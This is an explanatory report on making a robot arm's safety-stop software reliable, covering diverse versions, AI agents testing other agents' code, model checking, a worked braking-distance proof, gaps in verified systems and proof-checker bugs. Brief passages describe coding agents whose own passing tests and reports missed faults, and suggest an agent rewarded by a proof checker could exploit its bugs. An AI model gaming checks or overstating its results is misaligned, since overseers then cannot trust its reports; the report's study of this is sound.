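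Fault B is the extreme case because the error is in the specification. Whenever the gripper holds a heavy part, θ is 1, so adding versions does not help. Separating the teams may even make such errors harder to find. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, an important defence against wrong requirements. Airbus did use diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340.

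A company can also force the teams to work differently. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to two development methods, A and B, whose versions fail together with probability E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B). If the inputs that are hard under one method are easy under the other, the covariance is negative and the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would. For the arm, one programmer could calculate the boundary from the formula while the other looks it up in a table of distances measured in trials with people walking in. The second programmer could not omit a term from the formula, but the table would still share fault B if the testers again left the gripper empty.

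The model explains the problem but does not let a company measure it in a particular machine. To estimate θ for one input, the company would need many programs written by different people, and nobody commissions dozens of versions of a stopping function. Testing the finished pair does not solve this when the permitted failure rate is very low. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the failure rates demanded of life-critical systems.

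### What a reviewer adds

Reading a program takes less work than writing it again, and the UCLA experiment gives a small measure of how many faults it finds. According to the results Knight and Leveson quote, the UCLA team removed 82 faults from the six versions before accepting them. Testing after acceptance uncovered five more, and code inspection another six, none of them related. This is some evidence that readers catch faults that tests miss, but it doesn't give a detection rate, since nobody knows how many faults escaped both methods, and no second group of testers spent the same hours on further tests for comparison.

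Reviewers are probably also more likely to notice the missing term if they work out the distance from the specification before reading the arm's program. If they read the program first, they will find a line that multiplies walking speed by stopping time, perhaps with a comment that this is how far the person walks while the arm stops, and the calculation will look sensible.

Knight and Leveson cite a 1988 study by Shimeall and Leveson of eight versions of a program, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made versions fail together. They attribute this to the fact that people who devise test data tend to make the same errors as people who write the programs. Reviewers presumably do too, but the study concerned testing.

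### An AI model that tests another's program

Coding agents, AI models that write, run and repair programs on their own, bring back the problem of the single author. The same agent often writes both the program and its tests, then reports that everything passes. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, measured what happens when a second agent writes the tests instead.

The researchers used three small services written in Python, which handled documents and payments, room bookings and equipment loans. They planted 46 faults across the three services. Each fault was a single local change that passed a small set of visible tests but failed a hidden set. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5.5, the builder, wrote each service and its tests from a specification. A verifier, a model that had not seen the builder's conversation, then wrote separate tests. In the full procedure, the verifier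 first wrote tests from the specification alone, froze them, and then read the code and added more. It also received slightly altered copies of the program that its tests had failed to reject, so that it could strengthen the tests. The researchers ran each service five times and registered their two main hypotheses in advance.

| Who wrote the tests | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | Overall |
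|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification and code together | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification first, then code | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
| Another provider's model (GPT-5.5), specification first, then code | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

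The percentages are shares of the planted faults that the tests detected. The builder's tests and the full procedure with the same model did equally well on 34 of the 46 faults. The fresh verifier did better on 11 of the other 12, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). The model from another provider did no better overall than the builder. Sion and April compared only one model from each provider, so it may be that changing provider doesn't help, or simply that GPT-5.5 was the weaker tester in this set-up.

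The gain from a fresh context is similarly ambiguous, because some of the ten-point difference may come from extra effort rather than a fresh view. The full procedure used about 126,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per run of a service, on top of the builder's work, while the builder got no extra budget to improve its own tests.

More important for the arm, the builder never produced a faulty program. All 15 of its final programs passed the visible and hidden tests, so the experiment could not show whether a second model would catch a misunderstanding that the builder had written into the code. It did show that the builder implemented some subtle behaviour correctly but failed to test it. In the documents service, for instance, certain keys had to belong to a user and not to a login session. The builder got this right every time, but its tests never caught the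 planted version that got it wrong. This result is useful evidence about fault D, where working software goes wrong after an update and the old tests keep passing, but weaker evidence about fault A.

Reading the specification before the code also helped reveal ambiguities. The researchers had deliberately left two in the documents service, and these came up only when the builder's own model began with the specification alone. Such a verifier might ask what load the 0.3 s stopping time refers to, and so expose fault B.

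Under the full procedure, a rule that blocked release whenever any test failed would have stopped 14 of the 15 correct programs. The main cause of these false alarms was the researchers' own test-running software, which called some tests incorrectly. The builder pointed this out in one run. With that corrected, the rule would still have blocked eight correct programs, so someone has to examine each disputed test and decide whether the test or the program is wrong.

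### How far different models make the same mistakes

A better model from another company may still share the first model's blind spots, judging by measurements made outside programming. The 2025 paper *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Models agreed more often when they came from the same developer or shared an underlying architecture, and also when they were more accurate. Better models may therefore be worse at catching each other's remaining errors.

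*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. That comparison is a little unfair to voting, because weaker models dilute the vote and a user may not know beforehand which model is best.

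A program can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so errors in code might coincide less often. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 models, five programming languages and 224 problems of the kind set in programming contests. Combining five programs by majority vote raised the average share of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain that independent failures would have brought. When the same model wrote all the programs, the share of that gain fell below 30 percent. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the request.

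*Galapagos* (2024), an early tool, has a language model write variants of an existing reference program. If the reference contains a fault, a faithful variant will contain it too.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) avoided that problem by giving agents the original anti-missile specification from 1986. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 set-ups, and 48 of these produced a program that passed the 200 entry tests. They then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs, as in the original experiment.

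| | Students (Knight and Leveson) | AI agents (Ron and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 27 | 48 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures of one version, per million inputs | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures of three versions voting, per million inputs | about 40 | 131 |

Voting helped the agents' programs much less than the students', cutting failures to a third, against about a seventeenth for the students, even though shared failures were about four times as common as expected among the agents' programs and ten times among the students'. This is because when the agents' programs failed together, many of them failed on the same input. Three voting versions can fail only on an input that defeats at least two versions. The average trio of agents' programs failed on 131 of the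 429 such inputs, or 31 percent, while the average trio of students' programs failed on about 3 percent of theirs.

Results varied widely around the average. Of the 17,296 possible trios of agents' programs, 11,844 never failed, and Ron and colleagues conclude that the method is useful in practice. They trace many of the shared failures to passages in the specification that are ambiguous or especially hard. Knight and Leveson, who had rewritten the specification after an earlier trial, thought that none of their students' common faults came from ambiguity. Both may be right, since the two groups of programs may contain different faults. If ambiguity is the cause, a clearer specification would help more than another model.

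None of these experiments used safety-critical robot code. The anti-missile program comes closest, because it does geometry on sensor data as the arm's program does. But it receives all its data at once, so it cannot have a timing error like the Therac-25's or a delay like fault D, and it controls no brakes or load. A company that wants to know how much a second model would help with its arm would have to plant faults such as the missing reaction time in its own software and count how many the builder and the second model both miss.

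## How formal verification proves a robot's behaviour

A second programmer or AI model can test the arm's program only on the cases that somebody writes down or has time to run, whereas formal verification covers every case that a mathematical model of the machine allows. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a speed limit. A tester runs the program with one maximum speed, such as 2 m/s, while a proof can leave the maximum as a symbol and so cover every possible limit and all speeds up to it.

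### What goes in and what comes out

The engineer supplies a model, a property and some assumptions. The model describes what the program may do and how its surroundings may respond. The property is the requirement, written as a formula. For example, "the arm should not hit people" becomes "whenever the arm's speed is not zero, its distance from the person is greater than zero". The assumptions set limits on the surroundings, for instance that nobody walks faster than 1.6 m/s. Farrell and colleagues note that in many specifications, the system guarantees certain properties as long as certain assumptions hold.

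The model can let the person choose any direction and any speed up to the limit at every step. The property must hold for every choice, so the engineer does not have to predict what the person will do. The model can also leave the robot's own decisions open. The result then covers a family of programs, and a later improvement within that family may need no new proof.

If the tool finds a proof, the property holds in every behaviour of the model. If it finds a counterexample, it returns a sequence of events that breaks the property, which the engineer can replay to see whether the program, the model or the property is wrong. Sometimes the tool gives no answer because it runs out of time or memory, or cannot complete a step of the proof. This does not mean the program is faulty, since the tool may need a hint to prove a true statement.

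Most of the properties below are safety properties in the logical sense, which state that something bad never happens. A robot that never moves satisfies nearly all of them. Mitsch and colleagues therefore also proved liveness properties, which state that something good can or will happen, such as the robot reaching a waypoint. These proofs needed stronger assumptions. To prove that the robot can cross an intersection, they had to assume that the other vehicle keeps moving at some minimum speed, because no program can get a robot past an obstacle that blocks the way for ever.

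### Model checking

A model checker works out every state the model can reach and tests the property in each one. Suppose the example arm stops when a person enters its zone and starts again when an operator presses reset. Each state of the model records whether someone is inside the zone and whether the arm is running. The model treats entering and stopping as a single step, and the property is that the arm never runs with someone inside.

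1. The search begins with an empty zone and a running arm.
2. A person enters and the arm stops. The property still holds.
3. From here the person may leave, which is harmless, or the operator may press reset, which starts the arm with the person inside.

The model checker returns "enter, reset" as a counterexample. The engineer changes the program so that reset works only when the zone is empty, and runs the search again. The model can now reach only three of its four possible states, and the forbidden state is not one of them. Because the search has covered every reachable state, this proves that the model never enters the forbidden one.

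The method is best at finding errors that depend on the order of events, which are hard to test for. The Therac-25 failed in Tyler when an operator went back to a form that the program treated as finished. A search would have covered that sequence if the model let the operator move the cursor.

Formal verification becomes harder as the number of possible states grows. Each additional yes-or-no fact doubles that number, so 30 of them give about a billion. Engineers keep the number down by leaving out detail, for example by replacing exact distances with a few zones.

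Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, applied model checking to the safety controller of an imagined robot that patrols a nuclear store. The controller classifies radiation as green, amber or red and must command speed 2, 1 or 0 respectively. The researchers wrote this rule in CSP, a notation for sequences of events, so that a model checker called FDR could test it. They also checked that the controller never gets stuck and always responds to the same inputs in the same way. Both properties held, and FDR searched 209 states and 415 transitions to check each one.

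The verification needed more than one check because each covers a different kind of failure. For the speed rule, FDR compares the sequences of events that the controller can produce with those that the rule allows. It would reject a controller that responds to a red reading with speed 2, but accept one that freezes after the reading, because a controller that does nothing never produces a forbidden sequence. The check for getting stuck would catch the frozen controller.

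### Adding probabilities

When a hazard depends on chance, knowing its probability is more useful than a plain yes or no. In probabilistic model checking, the engineer assigns a probability to each step, and the tool calculates how likely the bad state is over all possible paths. Abeywickrama and colleagues built a second model of their robot for PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker. The robot visits a series of waypoints, and each move drains the battery and carries some risk of straying into a forbidden zone. In PRISM's notation, the question "what is the probability that the robot ever enters the forbidden zone?" is written P=? [F loc = 5], where F means "eventually" and location 5 is the forbidden zone.

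If the model includes only the waypoints, the probability that the robot strays is easy to calculate by hand. Assuming, for illustration, that each of four moves carries a 1 percent risk, the probability is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 percent. PRISM does the same calculation with the battery, the radiation levels and the controller's changes of mode included. It can also calculate averages, such as the expected number of radiation exposures per mission. Someone still has to estimate the risk of each move, usually from tests or operating records.

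### Theorem proving

A model checker of this kind cannot list the states of a moving arm, because distance and speed vary continuously. A theorem prover works with formulas instead. For example, it can check a proof that an arm braking at a constant rate b from speed v travels v²/2b before it stops. The arm's speed after time t is v − bt, so it stops at t = v/b. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it travels v/2 · v/b = v²/2b. A tester would have to try particular speeds, but this proof holds for every positive v and b. The prover checks that each step follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule, so it rejects a proof with an algebra mistake.

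A control program repeats the same loop as long as the robot is switched on, so engineers cannot check every pass individually. Instead, they look for an invariant, a statement that is true at the start, stays true through any single pass of the loop, and implies the property they want to prove. The property then holds however many times the loop runs.

### A proof worked through

Mitsch and colleagues studied wheeled robots that share a floor with moving obstacles. They call a robot passively safe if it is never moving when contact occurs, though someone may still walk into it once it has stopped. The example arm must meet the same requirement.

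In their model the robot may carry on or speed up only if its distance from the obstacle is greater than

v²/2b + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

- v is the robot's current speed.
- b is the rate at which it brakes.
- V is the highest speed of the obstacle, here a person.
- A is the robot's maximum acceleration.
- ε is the longest time that can pass before the robot makes its next decision, including delays in sensors and computer.

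The first term is the robot's braking distance. Braking takes v/b seconds, and the second term is how far the person walks in that time. The third term covers the time ε before the robot reacts, when both keep moving and the robot may be gaining speed. Any speed it gains also lengthens the braking, which is why the formula multiplies by A/b + 1.

The example arm moves at constant speed until it brakes, so A is 0 and the third term reduces to ε(v + V). With v = 1.0 m/s, V = 1.6 m/s, b = 3.33 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, the three terms are 0.15, 0.48 and 0.26 m, which add up to 0.89 m. This is the protective separation distance calculated earlier for the arm, without its 0.30 m of allowances. The stopping time T_s is v/b here, and the reaction time T_r is ε. If the arm could still be accelerating at 1 m/s² when the person came near, it would need 0.98 m.

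The model is a loop. In each pass, the person picks any velocity up to V. The robot then brakes, stays where it is if it has already stopped, or accelerates along a new curve if the distance test allows it. Braking is always allowed. Both then move for at most time ε before the next pass.

The invariant is that, whenever the robot is moving, its distance from the person is greater than v²/2b + V·v/b. In other words, it always has enough room to stop if it starts braking now. For the arm, with A = 0, the proof is short enough to follow by hand:

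1. *Start.* The arm is moving and nobody is within 0.89 m. The invariant requires only 0.63 m, so it holds.
2. *The arm brakes for a time t.* It covers vt − bt²/2 and the person covers at most Vt. Subtracting both, the remaining distance is greater than v²/2b + V·v/b − vt + bt²/2 − Vt. The arm's speed is now v − bt, for which the invariant requires (v − bt)²/2b + V(v − bt)/b. Multiplied out, this is the same expression, so the invariant still holds.
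3. *The arm has stopped and stays still.* The invariant concerns only a moving arm, so it holds.
4. *The arm carries on at speed v.* It may do this only after passing the distance test, so the distance was greater than v²/2b + V·v/b + ε(v + V). Within ε, the arm and the person together close at most ε(v + V). What remains is still greater than v²/2b + V·v/b, and the invariant holds.
5. *Conclusion.* No pass of the loop can break the invariant, so it always holds. It keeps the distance above zero for as long as the arm moves.

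Halfway through braking, for example, the arm is moving at 0.5 m/s and the invariant requires a gap of 0.28 m, the distance the arm and the person will together cover before the arm stops.

The full proof also covers acceleration and curved paths. To keep the algebra manageable, Mitsch and colleagues measured the distance separately along two axes of the floor and required the larger of the two to pass the test. The robot therefore needs more clearance in some directions. With the arm's values, it could have to brake for a person approaching diagonally who is as far as 1.26 m away. The researchers used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine a program with physical motion. It completed 85 percent of the proof steps automatically, but they had to supply the invariants.

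They also proved a version in which the robot's measured position may be wrong by up to some maximum amount, and the required distance grows by exactly that amount. The allowance Z serves the same purpose in the arm's formula. Because every quantity stays a symbol, changing a value does not require a new proof. After an update like the one in fault D, someone must measure the new ε, and then the engineer only has to put it into the formula.

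The theorem covers wheeled robots, modelled as points, that drive in arcs. A jointed arm would need its own model because its parts move at different speeds. The steps above still apply to the example arm because it and the person approach each other in a straight line.

### How the proof fails on fault A

With fault A, the distance test in the model becomes v²/2b + V·v/b + ε·v, or 0.73 m. The first three steps of the proof still work, but the fourth fails. The arm and the person together can close a distance of ε(v + V) in that step, and the test allows only ε·v. The proof would work only if the missing ε·V were zero or less, but ε and V are both positive.

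The leftover term, ε·V, shows the mistake because it is how far the person walks before the arm reacts. It also leads to a counterexample in which the person is 0.74 m away when the arm checks the distance. The faulty test lets the arm carry on, and 0.1 s later the gap is 0.48 m, but the arm needs 0.63 m to stop. The arm and the person collide while the arm is still moving at about 0.29 m/s.

This collision is a worst case in which the whole 0.30 m allowance is assumed to be used up. The proof has to cover that case, so the allowance cannot mask the error as it did when the programmer's colleague walked towards the arm.

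A failed proof is this informative only if the invariant is right. If the invariant is badly chosen, even a correct program produces formulas that nobody can prove. The model must also contain the formula that the programmer wrote. If an engineer instead copies the correct formula from the specification into the model, the proof succeeds and the error stays in the program. One remedy is to prove the code as well. Mitsch and colleagues mention an earlier project that used the theorem prover Isabelle to show that a C program followed the specification of the same obstacle-avoidance method. Another remedy is a runtime monitor, which compares the robot's behaviour with the model as the robot runs.

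### Robots that engineers have verified

Adam, Anisi and Ribeiro (2025), in *A Verification Methodology for Safety Assurance of RAS*, verified the safety controller of a farm robot that treats strawberry plants with ultraviolet light, which can injure people's eyes. They modelled the controller in RoboChart, a language in which engineers describe a robot's software as diagrams of states and transitions. A companion program, RoboTool, translates the diagrams for model checkers such as FDR and PRISM. The controller's input is a detected person, with the zone the person is in and whether that person has had training. Five requirements set the response:

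| Person | Zone | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Green | Sound an alert |
| Untrained | Green | Sound an alert and slow down |
| Trained | Yellow | Sound an alert and slow down |
| Untrained | Yellow | Turn off the light and stop |
| Either | Red | Turn off the light and stop |

The controller must complete each response within two time units. The researchers assumed that detections arrive at most once per time unit. Their version of CSP treats the passing of time as an event, so a controller that misses the deadline produces a forbidden sequence. FDR finished within seconds and found no counterexample.

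This is good evidence that the controller's logic is right, but the proof covers only what happens after the robot has detected someone. In their risk analysis, the team singled out the possibility that the robot, while changing rows, would fail to notice a person entering the danger zone. They dealt with that risk separately, using PRISM to estimate that the detector had to be 70 percent accurate. It reached 94 percent in the laboratory. The study shows that the method suits a real design, but because the check found no errors in the controller, it doesn't show how many mistakes the method would catch.

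Writing requirements in CSP takes specialist knowledge, which most robot engineers lack. Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, automated much of this work. An engineer fills in a template in restricted English, and their software turns it into a formal property, passes it to FDR, PRISM or Isabelle, and enters the result in the robot's assurance case. A safety case is one kind of assurance case. They tried the method on a robot that removes screws, the safety monitor of an underwater vehicle, a mail delivery robot and a high-voltage controller that could cause a fire.

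The main attraction is that the checks can run again whenever the model changes. Rerunning them would catch fault D if someone entered the new delay in the model. When a requirement changes, a person still has to write it in the restricted English.

The closest case to the example arm is a robot arm for catching space debris, one of the case studies that Farrell and colleagues describe. Its engineers started from an existing system rather than one designed to be easy to prove. They wrote 20 requirements for tasks such as choosing a grasping point, avoiding collisions and applying the right force. They checked the software with Dafny, a programming language that comes with a prover, and added monitors that watched the arm as it ran. The monitors could detect faults that the engineers deliberately introduced. Trials on real equipment showed that the hardware could not always meet requirements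 that had appeared satisfied in simulation.

### What a proof costs

Verified software remains rare. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes this mainly to the effort of writing proofs by hand, not to any limit in the theory. The standard example of software verified by hand is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer's memory, devices and other programs. According to *PROMISE* (2026), seL4 was the first complete general-purpose kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code does what its specification requires. The proof links an abstract description of the kernel to the C program through several intermediate layers. Proofs this large can also be slow for computers to process. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that a single step in one part of seL4's proof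 takes more than a minute.

By late 2026, AI agents were writing proofs of a similar kind. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small kernel of 6,657 lines that was not designed for verification. AI agents helped write the proof, which runs to about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for every line of the kernel. The work took 102 days from the first idea, including building the underlying framework. The researchers also found 11 bugs in the kernel, some of which would have crashed it.

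The main theorem limits what can appear on the screen. If a user types a command to print "hello world", for example, the only possible output is "hello world" or one of a list of permitted errors. The proof covers eight processor cores working at once, interruptions by devices and sudden losses of power. Because the theorem proves only a safety property, a kernel that never printed anything would also satisfy it. The researchers ran the system to confirm that it does respond.

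*Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026) describes an agent that turned two written mathematical proofs into Isabelle, each taking about 2,000 lines and about $140 in model charges. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that agents wrote and formally verified, and estimates that the cost of this kind of assurance fell by a factor of 20 to 40. That estimate comes from the people who did the work, and no other team has built the same software by hand for comparison.

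People still did much of the work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich laid out the overall plan and helped design the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. Proving only some of a project's properties can also be misleading. The benchmark *Vero* (2026) gives agents credit only if they prove every property in a project, because the easy ones can inflate a score and an unproved property may mean that the code is wrong.

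None of these projects verified a robot. A robot proof also needs a model of physical motion, and AI-written proofs do not make it easier to find out how fast people walk or how quickly a loaded arm brakes. AI-written proofs would probably help robot makers by making it practical to verify the program itself as well as a model of it. This would catch fault A, which can remain in the program even when the model is correct.

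### Whose mistakes a proof catches

A machine-checked proof does not require trust in whoever wrote the program or the proof, whether an expert, a beginner or an AI model, because a small, separate program checks every step. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not have to read their 1.6 million lines, but they did have to trust the proof checker, their model of the hardware and the statement of the theorem. Even the official description of the processor, on which their model relied, contained a bug that they found and corrected.

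Agents' own reports cannot replace such a check. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents built verified programs to check the output of automated solvers. Independent review and testing found faults in several pieces of work that had passed all the tests of the agent that produced them. One verified checker could still print the wrong verdict.

The specification has no comparable safeguard. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes an encryption component that worked for only one of its possible settings, although the proof had succeeded. In another case the proof was correct but "the relevant property had never been specified". Abeywickrama and colleagues describe one of their PRISM properties as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers the robot's cautious mode, but the formula requires only that a warning and the cautious mode occur together at some point. A robot that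 stayed out of cautious mode at the first warning and entered it at the second would pass.

For the arm, whether a proof catches fault A depends on who writes the model. If the programmer who made the fault writes it with the same mistaken belief, the person in the model stands still during the reaction time, and the gap closes by ε·v instead of ε(v + V). The faulty distance of 0.73 m is correct in this model, so the prover accepts it. Like the programmer's own tests, the proof has only checked his code against the belief he used to write it.

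Even so, the proof leaves much less for a second person to review. The model and property for the arm fit on one page, while the program and its tests may run to thousands of lines. If a colleague writes that page from the specification without seeing the code, fault A can go undetected only if the colleague also forgets that the person keeps walking. Knight and Leveson found this kind of shared mistake among their students.

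## What a formal proof does not cover

A correct proof does not prevent an accident if the requirement is wrong or the model differs from the real machine. Unverified code around the verified part can also fail, and so can the tool that checks the proof.

### A correct proof of an unsafe distance

In fault B, the program and the proof are both correct. An engineer relies on the stopping time of 0.3 s, measured with an empty gripper, to calculate a braking rate of 3.33 m/s². The distance formula that Mitsch and colleagues proved then gives 0.89 m, or 1.19 m with the allowances. The theorem prover confirms that an arm with this braking rate is never moving when contact occurs.

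With a part in its gripper, the arm brakes at only 2.0 m/s², and at that rate the same formula requires 1.31 m before allowances. The loaded arm can therefore hit someone while it is still moving. The theorem is still true, but it assumes harder braking than the loaded arm achieves.

Whether the mistake is in the requirement or the model depends on which property the engineer chose to prove. If the property is "the arm brakes whenever a person is within 1.19 m", the requirement is wrong, because meeting it does not prevent contact. If the property is "the arm is never moving when contact occurs", the requirement is right and the model is wrong, because it uses a braking rate that the loaded arm cannot reach. The second property is the better choice because, to prove it, the engineer has to state the braking rate as an assumption, which a technician can test with the heaviest part. The required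 distance grows as braking gets weaker, so a proof for the weakest braking in permitted use also covers every other load.

### Requirements with something missing

The specification for verified software can also omit a requirement altogether. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several computers so that the service survives if one fails. Networks sometimes deliver a message twice, but a request to add one to a counter should still add only one. IronFleet's program discarded duplicate requests, but its specification did not require this. The researchers switched off this safeguard by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed verification.

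IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because their definition of correct behaviour did not require each request to be handled exactly once. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. A company that built on IronFleet without reading that comment could easily have assumed the proof covered duplicates.

Fonseca and colleagues also wrote a tool that disables random pieces of a program and reruns the proof. If the proof still succeeds, the specification probably doesn't cover what the disabled piece did. Finding the gap in IronFleet took an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on the function they altered. In the arm's case, an engineer could remove the code that keeps it still until an operator presses reset. If the proof still succeeds, the restart condition is missing from the specification. This technique would not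 expose fault B, where the specification includes the stopping time but gives the wrong value.

### Models with something missing

*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2020) uses the term "reality gap" for the difference between the engineers' model of the surroundings and the real world. The arm's model has one person, who approaches in a straight line at no more than 1.6 m/s, and brakes that always work equally well. On a real factory floor, someone may trip and fall towards the arm, and brakes wear. The proof also does not rule out the gripper dropping a heavy part on someone's foot while the arm is still, because the model has no falling parts.

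Models of computers are easier to get right, but they can have gaps too. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into processor instructions, and its developers proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of the code. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) found in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* that CompCert's model of one processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert therefore produced instructions that the processor could not represent. The program that processes CompCert's output rejected them, so nobody would have run the faulty code.

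### Unverified code around the verified part

Verified programs usually depend on ordinary code to reach the network, the disk or the motors. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in the three verified systems they studied, and 11 of them were in this connecting layer. In Verdi, one of the three systems, the layer could only handle requests that arrived in one piece, and the server crashed when one arrived in parts. Nine of the 11 bugs made servers crash or hang. Of the other five, two were in specifications and three in verification tools.

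The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves in more than eight months of searching. IronFleet had the least unverified code and no bugs in its connecting layer. Three prototypes are a small sample, but the results are good evidence that the proofs worked where the developers applied them.

Yang and colleagues had seen the same pattern in CompCert. They generated random programs, translated each with several compilers and compared the results, uncovering more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. An unverified early stage of CompCert had six bugs that silently produced wrong code. The researchers found none in its verified optimisation stages, despite using about six years of processor time, but found bugs in the corresponding part of every other compiler. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to more of the early stage.

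A more recent case is lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified. One of its main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. In an experiment from April 2026, described in kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, another AI agent ran the program more than 105 million times on damaged or malicious input. The agent found two faults:

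- The part that opens archive files, which nobody had verified, crashed when a tiny file claimed to contain several exabytes of data.
- The software that runs Lean programs, which every Lean proof assumes to be correct, reserved too little memory. To store n bytes it requests n + 24, and when n is close to the largest number the computer can hold, the sum rolls over to about 23. The Therac-25 skipped its turntable check because of the same kind of rollover.

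The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. This is weaker evidence for the proofs than it seems, because the Lean language prevents most such errors even in unverified programs.

Sometimes engineers verify only a design and then write the program by hand, so the program can still contain bugs. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes bugs in several programs based on Raft, a formally specified method for keeping copies of data in agreement. Antithesis sells testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the crashes in Verdi, which also implements Raft, support it.

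The arm's connecting layer includes the camera driver, the link to the brakes and the operating system, which decides when the control program runs. All of these affect the reaction time, so the update in fault D could add its 0.1 s in this layer without changing any verified code.

### Faults in the proof tools

Two of the tool bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found could together hide a complete failure of verification. IronFleet's build program read the verifier's report only as far as the line that counts errors. The verifier reported prover crashes on a later line, so the build program missed them and accepted whatever program it was checking. IronFleet also came with incompatible libraries that made the prover crash. A user could therefore see a successful result when nothing had been proved. A simple precaution is to include a known-incorrect program in every run and check that the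 tools reject it.

These bugs were outside the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. In July 2026, people also found faults in that part of the proof checker Lean. Its kernel, the small program that checks every step, accepted specially written proofs of "false", a statement from which any theorem follows. Lean (2026) credits one discovery to Patrick Hulin, with help from the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Ramana Kumar found another and used it, with AI assistance, to "disprove" the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers as saying they issued a fix an hour after receiving the report.

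Two months later, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a false proof that exploited a fault in a Lean function for cutting up text. The fault was outside the kernel, but Lean still marked the proof as correct.

A second proof checker helps, but both checkers may accept the same invalid proof. Kumar's bug did not affect nanoda, an independently written checker for Lean proofs. However, nanoda had a different bug at the time, and the Lean project reports that Kumar showed how a single proof could exploit both. An engineer would be very unlikely to write such a proof by mistake. AI agents may be a greater risk, because an agent that is rewarded whenever the checker accepts its proof could find such a fault while trying many different proofs.

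### Proving a property of a neural network

The arm's detector is a neural network, which computes a result from an image through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training sets the numbers in these calculations, called parameters, so no readable line of the program defines a person. The network is still a mathematical function, so engineers can prove things about it. They specify an input region, which is a set of possible inputs, and an output property that must hold for every input in the region.

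The classic example is a group of 45 small networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The networks give steering advice, according to MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*. Each has five inputs, which describe the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft. An engineer can therefore define a region such as "the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching", with a range for each input, and require that the network never reports the way as clear within it.

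A two-neuron network is enough to show how the proofs work. Suppose it receives a person's sideways position x, between −1 and 1 m from the arm's centre line, and should output the person's distance from that line. The first neuron outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The second outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, and the property to be proved is that this sum never exceeds 1.5 m.

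1. *Simple bounds.* Each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2. This does not prove the property, because it ignores the fact that the two neurons can't both output 1 for the same x.
2. *Linear bounds.* Over this range, the first neuron's output is at most (1 + x)/2 and the second's is at most (1 − x)/2. When these are added, x cancels out and the sum is at most 1, which proves the property.
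3. *Splitting.* If x is positive or zero, the second neuron outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. The same argument works for negative x, so this also proves the property.

Bound propagation computes limits like those in the first two steps, one layer at a time. It is fast, but the limits usually get looser with each layer and may become too loose to prove a true property. Splitting can then give an exact answer for networks built from neurons like these, but it takes much more computation. Each neuron has two cases, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Verifiers use bounds to rule out most of them without examining each one.

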